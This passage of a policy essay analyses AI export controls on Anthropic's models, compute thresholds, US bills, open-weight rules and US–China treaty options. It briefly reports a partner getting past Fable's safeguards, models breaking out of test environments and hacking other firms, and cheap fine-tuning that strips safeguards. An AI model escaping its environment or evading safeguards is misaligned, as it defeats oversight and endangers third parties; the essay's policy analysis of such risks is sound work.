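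The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein cites reports that the partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

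Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports from Lutnick's letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The stated aim was therefore to deny such users access, but the complaint that set off the episode was about faulty safeguards, which matter just as much when the user is an American criminal. The control was based on nationality, so it would have left that criminal's access alone if Anthropic had had a quick way to tell Americans from foreigners.

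The government relaxed the control in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, of 26 June, which let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, and that the company said it would restore access the next day. The Commerce Department had used export law to get safety commitments from a domestic developer, without any domestic safety law.

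### The legal basis, and the compute line that Commerce did not use

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an end-use control that lets BIS tell a company, in what officials call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, often before a public rule. Nobody had previously used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

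Neither ground involves a compute threshold, and Lutnick identified the two models by name. He could have used the threshold in the Diffusion Rule's category for closed weights, which was unenforced but still in the regulations. It would not have helped much, because people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights.

The main legal weakness is that answering a foreigner's question may not export anything. BIS had long held that remote use was not an export. In January the House passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS limited "release" to cases that actually reveal the underlying technology, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers.

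The Commerce Department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distil its own model from enough of those answers. The essay argues that the rules for ordinary software give this reply little support. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code, the version programmers write, from object code, the version machines run. Yet those rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The worry about distillation is technically reasonable, but Congress would probably have to change the law to act on it this way. When BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in November, it avoided this problem by requiring the licence for the chips.

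S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the department had not consulted other agencies through a formal review and was not required to. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office asked whether any other developer had received such a letter and whether a public rule would follow.

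Those questions point to an advantage of compute thresholds unrelated to predicting danger. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Anthropic's main competitors too. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with similar hacking skills the same way, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already cut ties with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Whatever the officials' motives, a letter that names one company's products invites suspicion that a published number doesn't. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical characteristics that concern it and publish a temporary export category based on them.

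### A framework with an unpublished line

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up a way for the government to examine new models before release. The order doesn't mention compute. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the director of the NSA decides that its cyber abilities pass a threshold on a classified set of tests.

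Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. By its terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence. Yet the Commerce Department imposed a licence on Anthropic within two weeks by other means, and Mayer Brown describes another developer (OpenAI, with GPT-5.6) that first released its model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

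The order covers American developers, whom a policy of denial would normally exempt, but only for cyber ability. It would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. The NSA is also an awkward choice because, although it has the expertise to judge hacking models, it breaks into foreign networks and could want those abilities for itself.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finished the framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not determine in October which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the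 framework's preview.

A classified test comes closer to measuring danger than a FLOP count does, and its secrecy makes it harder to game. But a developer can learn its status under the order only by asking. A published compute threshold could serve as the first filter, so developers would know when to ask.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three bills would put oversight of domestic developers into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department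 with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal standard to meet | Approval | To meet government safety standards |
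| Distinctive power or duty | Extra duties for the biggest spenders | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for what models do to third parties |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Higher tiers depend on how much the entity and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous three years. Spending is a better measure of size than revenue here, because it would catch a rich laboratory with nothing yet to sell.

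How much government work the bill covers probably depends on the phrase "in interstate or foreign commerce." A contractor that trains a model for the Pentagon is in commerce, but it is less clear that a Pentagon laboratory training its own model is. Courts are also reluctant to read a general law as binding the federal government unless Congress makes that clear. A Commerce Department regulator under the other two bills would face the same difficulty, and would have little chance of inspecting a classified military project without explicit authority.

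The SAFE AI Act draft would go furthest in regulating what companies do internally. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. This matters for loss of control because a dangerous model might first cause harm inside its developer's own systems. Hashim and colleagues think the power to require human oversight would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. A supporter of denial might dislike that because it could slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justifies federal rules partly by pointing out that companies' models have broken out of test environments and hacked other firms. Export controls could not have prevented those accidents, because the models belonged to American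 companies.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. The White House is moving sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Open-weight models

Export rules mostly do not restrict open-weight models. The Diffusion Rule exempted them, and American export regulations have a broader exception for published technology and software. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception for Fable, but the exception fits a model that anyone can download much better than one that stays on its owner's servers.

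The exception makes some sense, since a licence can't keep model weights from China once they are public. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because it ran every copy, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies others have downloaded, so any control has to apply before publication. Under Executive Order 14409's framework, the developer could let the government test the model privately for a month, but early access for trusted partners would protect defenders only until the weights were released.

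Safety laws do cover open-weight developers. The EU's AI Act waives some documentation duties for open-source models, but the waiver ends when a model poses systemic risk, so above 10^25 operations its publisher has to do the same testing as OpenAI. The difficulty comes afterwards, when somebody else changes the model. Legislators have tried several ways of deciding when that person becomes responsible:

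- California's vetoed SB 1047, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it, would have treated a large model as a new one if the modifier used more than 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.
- The European Commission's guidelines make the modifier responsible if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute.
- SB 53 covers only a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

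Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^25 for reinforcement learning. That is about three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and it might improve the model a great deal. But it is only 5% of the original compute, so the company would not become responsible under any of these tests. Fine-tuning the model just to remove its safeguards would take far less. Limits low enough to cover that would also cover thousands of researchers and small firms who adapt models for harmless reasons.

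The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts compute from the original training run plus any later "substantial modification". If whoever modifies a model counts as having trained the result, a start-up that substantially changed a very large open model could become a frontier developer. Sacks's warning about Silicon Valley described this danger, and Congress could remove it by copying California's wording.

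Foreign publishers are harder still to reach. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, and the FRONTIER Act's mention of foreign commerce might cover a Chinese company whose models Americans use. But a regulator has little leverage over a company with no staff or assets in the country. The regulator could order American hosting sites to remove the model files, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies.

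The two aims differ most over how to treat a Chinese open-weight model. Supporters of denying AI to China have little reason to control who downloads it, because China already has it, and they may even welcome American companies studying it. Someone trying to prevent an engineered epidemic would worry about that model more than almost any other, since anyone could run it without safeguards and its developer would not answer to an American regulator.

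## Should one regime serve both aims, or two?

A government that wants to hold back a rival and also prevent catastrophes can write one set of rules or two. Three invented cases help compare the options. A laboratory in a rival state trains a ship detector for its navy with about 10^17 operations. A domestic university trains a protein-design model with 5 × 10^23 operations. A domestic company trains a general-purpose model for the country's armed forces with 3 × 10^26 operations, and that model can break into hardened networks.

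### Four designs and three cases

The table assumes a general threshold of 10^25 operations and, where thresholds are separate, a lower one of 10^23 for biological models.

| Design | Rival's ship detector | University's protein model | Company's model for its own military |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal threshold | Missed | Missed | Covered, unless the law exempts defence |
| One threshold plus country tiers | Missed | Missed | Controlled only if exported |
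| Separate thresholds, with end-use controls for military systems | Covered by its purpose | Covered | Covered by the safety rules only |
| Compute filter, then capability tests | Missed by the filter | Tested only if the filter has a lower level for biology | Tested |

A universal threshold has to treat everyone who crosses it the same way. If that means refusing permission to train, a company can't build the model its own army ordered. If it means requiring a report and some tests, a frontier developer in a rival state faces almost no obstacle and may never send the report. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover the ship detector would be impractical, because it would also cover models that students train for coursework.

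Country tiers solve the problem of the shared consequence because the government can require paperwork from an ally and refuse a rival. The 2025 Diffusion Rule worked this way. But tiers effectively miss all three cases, because the ship detector needs too little compute and the university and the company are both in the home country, where the tiers don't apply. These cases somewhat understate the value of tiers, which would work much better against a company in the rival state that wanted 50,000 chips for a frontier model. To reach the university and the company, the government would have to add domestic duties, which would create two regimes in one document.

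Separate thresholds cover all three systems, but their effects differ greatly. An end-use control can forbid domestic firms to sell chips or software for the ship detector, but the laboratory can train it on a few old chips it already owns. A biological threshold of 10^23 operations would have more effect on the university. CFG notes that several American universities had announced clusters of 100 to 300 H100 chips by 2024. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 300 of them would pass the threshold in about ten days, so it would apply to real campuses. The company would have the same safety duties as any other developer, provided the law did not exempt defence work and the regulator had inspectors with security clearances.

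A compute filter followed by tests suits the company's model best. The tests would reveal its hacking ability, and the regulator could then demand strong protection for the weights without forbidding the army to use the model. The compute filter would exempt the ship detector from testing.

### Live benchmarks

Gupta and Reddie want to set benchmarks first and derive the compute thresholds from them. The benchmarks would cover three groups of weapons-related tasks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and military functions such as recognising targets. Each would specify the data, the measure of success, the test conditions and the hardware. A cyber benchmark might record how quickly and how often a model produces a working exploit in a sealed environment, with and without access to the program's code. A military benchmark might measure target recognition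 as the sensor degrades, or whether simulated drones finish their task after losses. They insist on measuring what a system can do, because a model can answer hard questions about dangerous chemicals without being able to design a way to make one.

The benchmarks would be live, meaning evaluators would keep running them on new systems. A chip maker seeking an export licence would have to lend its new hardware to the evaluators, and a company with a large private dataset for training generative AI would have to provide a representative sample. University researchers and trusted outside groups would then build the best systems they could from the hardware and data. The National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power, would supply an isolated facility. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would design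 the tests.

The Commerce Department would reset the thresholds based on the evaluation results. If the evaluators found that a cluster of mid-range chips could discover software flaws automatically, for example, the department would have to update its limits at once to cover those chips.

This procedure works poorly for Gupta's own best example. He and his colleagues trained their ship detector on ten P100s, 2016 chips that each score roughly 300 TPP, about a sixteenth of BIS's threshold. A limit reset to that level would cover ordinary gaming cards, and no government could enforce it. The benchmark would still be useful, because officials would learn from it to control buyers or training images instead of hardware. For hacking, where recent gains have come from very large models, a reset threshold makes more sense.

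One objection is the amount of work this plan requires. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a single cyber range, while this plan needs a suite of tests in three fields, repeated for each new kind of chip. In chemistry and biology, computer predictions can only partly replace laboratory work.

Secrecy is harder to resolve. Publishing a benchmark can show weapons designers which methods work, but keeping it secret leaves exporters unable to dispute a threshold. Gupta and Reddie would publish how the tests work and the overall results, with narrow redactions, and would give independent researchers and civil society a say in running the tests. That seems workable for image recognition, but for pathogens even a ranking of the tools could help someone who wants to misuse them. The evaluators would also be building the most dangerous systems they could, so their facility would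 be an obvious target for spies.

Developers submit models for testing only when they choose to or when the law can make them. A rival state's naval laboratory will not send its ship detector to an American test centre. Gupta and Reddie's design partly avoids this problem, because researchers who build their own detector from the same chips can estimate what a rival could achieve. The estimate helps to set a limit on hardware but gives no information about a particular foreign model or images that only the rival holds.

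Two policies could use the same tests but set different thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe a method in which a regulator decides how much risk to accept, then works back through a model of how the harm would occur to find the capability at which the risk becomes too high. An official concerned with denial would start from a different harm, such as the loss of warships, and could set the threshold at a different score on the same benchmark.

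### The case for one regime

The best argument for combining the aims is that both depend on the same few thousand buildings full of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he posted online in July 2025, divides the work among four institutions:

- Domestic regulators would require notice of the largest training runs, starting at around 10^26 operations, and might later require approval before training and before release.
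- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common safety standards and eventually inspect data centres.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar members from selling large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models, somewhat as several allied countries developed the F-35 fighter jet together.

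Access to chips is the incentive in all four. A company that broke the domestic rules would lose its supply, as would a country that failed inspection. Once the partnership was well established, chip makers might sell their newest products only to it, which would draw in the remaining private projects without a formal ban. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks officials could start a registry of advanced chips with reports from just six companies. The same trained staff could use it to find where smuggled chips had left the supply chain, for customs, and to notice undeclared clusters, for safety inspections.

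The measurements overlap as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears human extinction from advanced AI. It measures computing power with BIS's formula for TPP, but it requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP, which is one forty-seventh of BIS's limit on remote access for Chinese companies. Officials can therefore use the same unit for both aims and set a different threshold for each.

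A combined regime might also attract more political support, because a legislator worried about Chinese missiles and one worried about engineered epidemics could both vote for a chip registry. Scher and colleagues hope for such a coalition, since a halt to AI progress would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and the risk of war. But they admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, which supporters of denial want to keep. The coalition would probably agree on tracking chips and protecting weights but split over limits on American models. Combining the two aims is also risky when one half is unpopular, because the other half can be lost with it, as happened with the Diffusion Rule.

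Belfield's plan shows how a combined regime could leave China out. Present controls cut China off from the best American chips, and he argues that a Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer a way back to any country that could prove it met the standards. But he expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage. Inspectors would then visit data centres in Japan and France, while Chinese developers kept using Huawei's chips without outside supervision. This would serve denial as long as those chips were worse, but as a way to reduce risk it would miss the developers that American regulators already have the most trouble reaching.

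### The case for two

Suppose Washington told Beijing that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were too dangerous to develop without supervision, and in the same year paid an American company to build one for the Pentagon, exempt from the civilian rules. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the limit was meant to protect an American military lead. They might be wrong about the motive, but they would have no way to check.

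The nuclear treaty is similarly unequal. It lets the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and bars the other members from having them. Belfield acknowledges that critics call this unfair, and he expects the same complaint about chips from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Still, 191 parties have joined the treaty, so an unequal bargain can last. But the countries that gave up the bomb received access to civilian nuclear technology in return, and most had little prospect of building a bomb anyway. China already trains models only months behind the American frontier, so it has far less reason to accept a lower rank.

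Denial also assumes a hostile rival and works better the less the rival learns, while risk reduction needs the rival to report accidents, admit inspectors and share testing methods. The difference is greatest for open-weight models. American export officials can't prevent a Chinese company from publishing a model that helps people make weapons, but Chinese regulators can. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Beijing is using open-source AI to court the rest of the world, so it would want something in exchange for restraint, very likely chips.

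That possible trade is a reason to keep the aims together, at least in negotiation, because a single negotiator could offer chips in return for limits on publication. It is also a reason for distrust. A government that had promised its hawks never to sell those chips could not make the offer, and a rival that expected to lose its chips after the next election would refuse it.

The Cold War offers some evidence for two regimes. Through CoCom, the United States and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union for decades. During the same period, Washington and Moscow signed treaties limiting their own missiles, beginning with SALT I in 1972. Neither side had to trust the other or give up its export policy. At first they checked compliance with satellites and other intelligence, because the Soviet government refused inspections on its territory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range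 missiles, each side allowed inspections for thirteen years, including continuous monitoring at the gates of a former missile plant. But those treaties restrained the two militaries directly, while many AI safety laws do not cover the military.

Training runs are harder to see from space than missile silos. The largest data centres are visible, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. But finding a data centre is much easier than learning what its chips are computing, so an AI treaty would need inspectors inside data centres much sooner than the missile treaties needed them at missile sites.

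### How proposed treaties treat armed forces

Scher and colleagues' draft would bind governments as well as companies. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, with no exemption for armed forces. The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the training code on site for runs between the two thresholds.

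The company's model for its own army would use 300 times the compute limit, so nobody could lawfully train it. The university's protein model falls in the middle band and would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the treaty's technical body had created an easier route for medical work. A university cluster of 300 H100s would also have to be monitored. The rival navy's ship detector uses 1/100,000 of the compute that would trigger any check. These outcomes suit a treaty written to prevent superintelligence, and they probably make it easier to sign, because neither army would have to give up its drones.

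Verifying that armed forces comply would be difficult. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies will not want monitors in their data centres, so the draft allows sensitive sites more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. They concede that other members might think this unfair. Surprise inspections also need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so either great power could block one on its own soil. Each would then have to rely on its spies and on defectors, roughly as under the early missile treaties.

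Under their draft agreement, members would also refuse AI chips by default to countries outside it, and they could use sanctions or stronger measures against anyone building superintelligence. But China would sit on the council, and a country could obtain chips by joining and accepting inspection. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, no Chinese developer could have improved its position by being careful. A safety regime can probably include denial without losing the rival's consent if the rival helps decide whom to deny.

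A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. As Belfield describes it, an International AI Organisation would certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting individual companies, much as the UN's civil aviation body checks how well countries supervise their airlines. Leaving out armed forces makes it easier for governments to join, because they would not have to open military sites to foreign inspectors. But it also leaves out any model a company builds for its own country's army. The company might later sell the same model to the public, and the civilian standards would apply only then.

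Belfield's plan is less clear on this point. He quotes the IAEA statute's rule that the agency's assistance must not further any military purpose, but in adapting it for AI he asks only that nobody develop or deploy frontier models in an "unsafe or insecure manner". The allied partnership could therefore train a model for its members' armies, and his comparison with a fighter jet suggests that the United States would have first use of it. Building the model this way might well be safer than leaving it to one firm. It would not reassure China much, although Belfield proposes sending rivals redacted risk assessments and test results.

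None of the three proposals would control the ship detector. Governments that wanted to limit such weapons would need a different agreement, about how armies use AI.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The two governments have begun with that subject. Their presidents discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the presidents had signed nothing and that the chips the United States had licensed for China were still not moving in September. That month, officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg describes.

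The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September and Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) summarises China's account, in which Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Rivals can most easily start with misuse by third parties, since neither has to admit that its own models or armed forces are a danger.

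The leaders went further at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent added that this had nothing to do with competition.

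Washington's limit on Chinese companies' remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China had threatened countermeasures. The presidents talked anyway, which is modest evidence that safety talks can survive alongside chip controls when officials describe the two as separate. It is only modest because neither side has had to give anything up in the talks so far. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. If one of them asked to inspect the other's data centres, or to stop a training run, the chip controls might matter much more.

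The Shenzhen understanding has no compute threshold, and it applies to the three cases differently than the safety laws do. It could cover the rival's ship detector if the navy put it on a missile that chose its own targets and if an attack on a warship counted as a major military action. It would allow the company's model to plan such an attack if an officer made the decision. The understanding doesn't cover the protein model. To check compliance, each side would need records of who had approved a strike and what they knew at the time, which can't be inferred from training compute.
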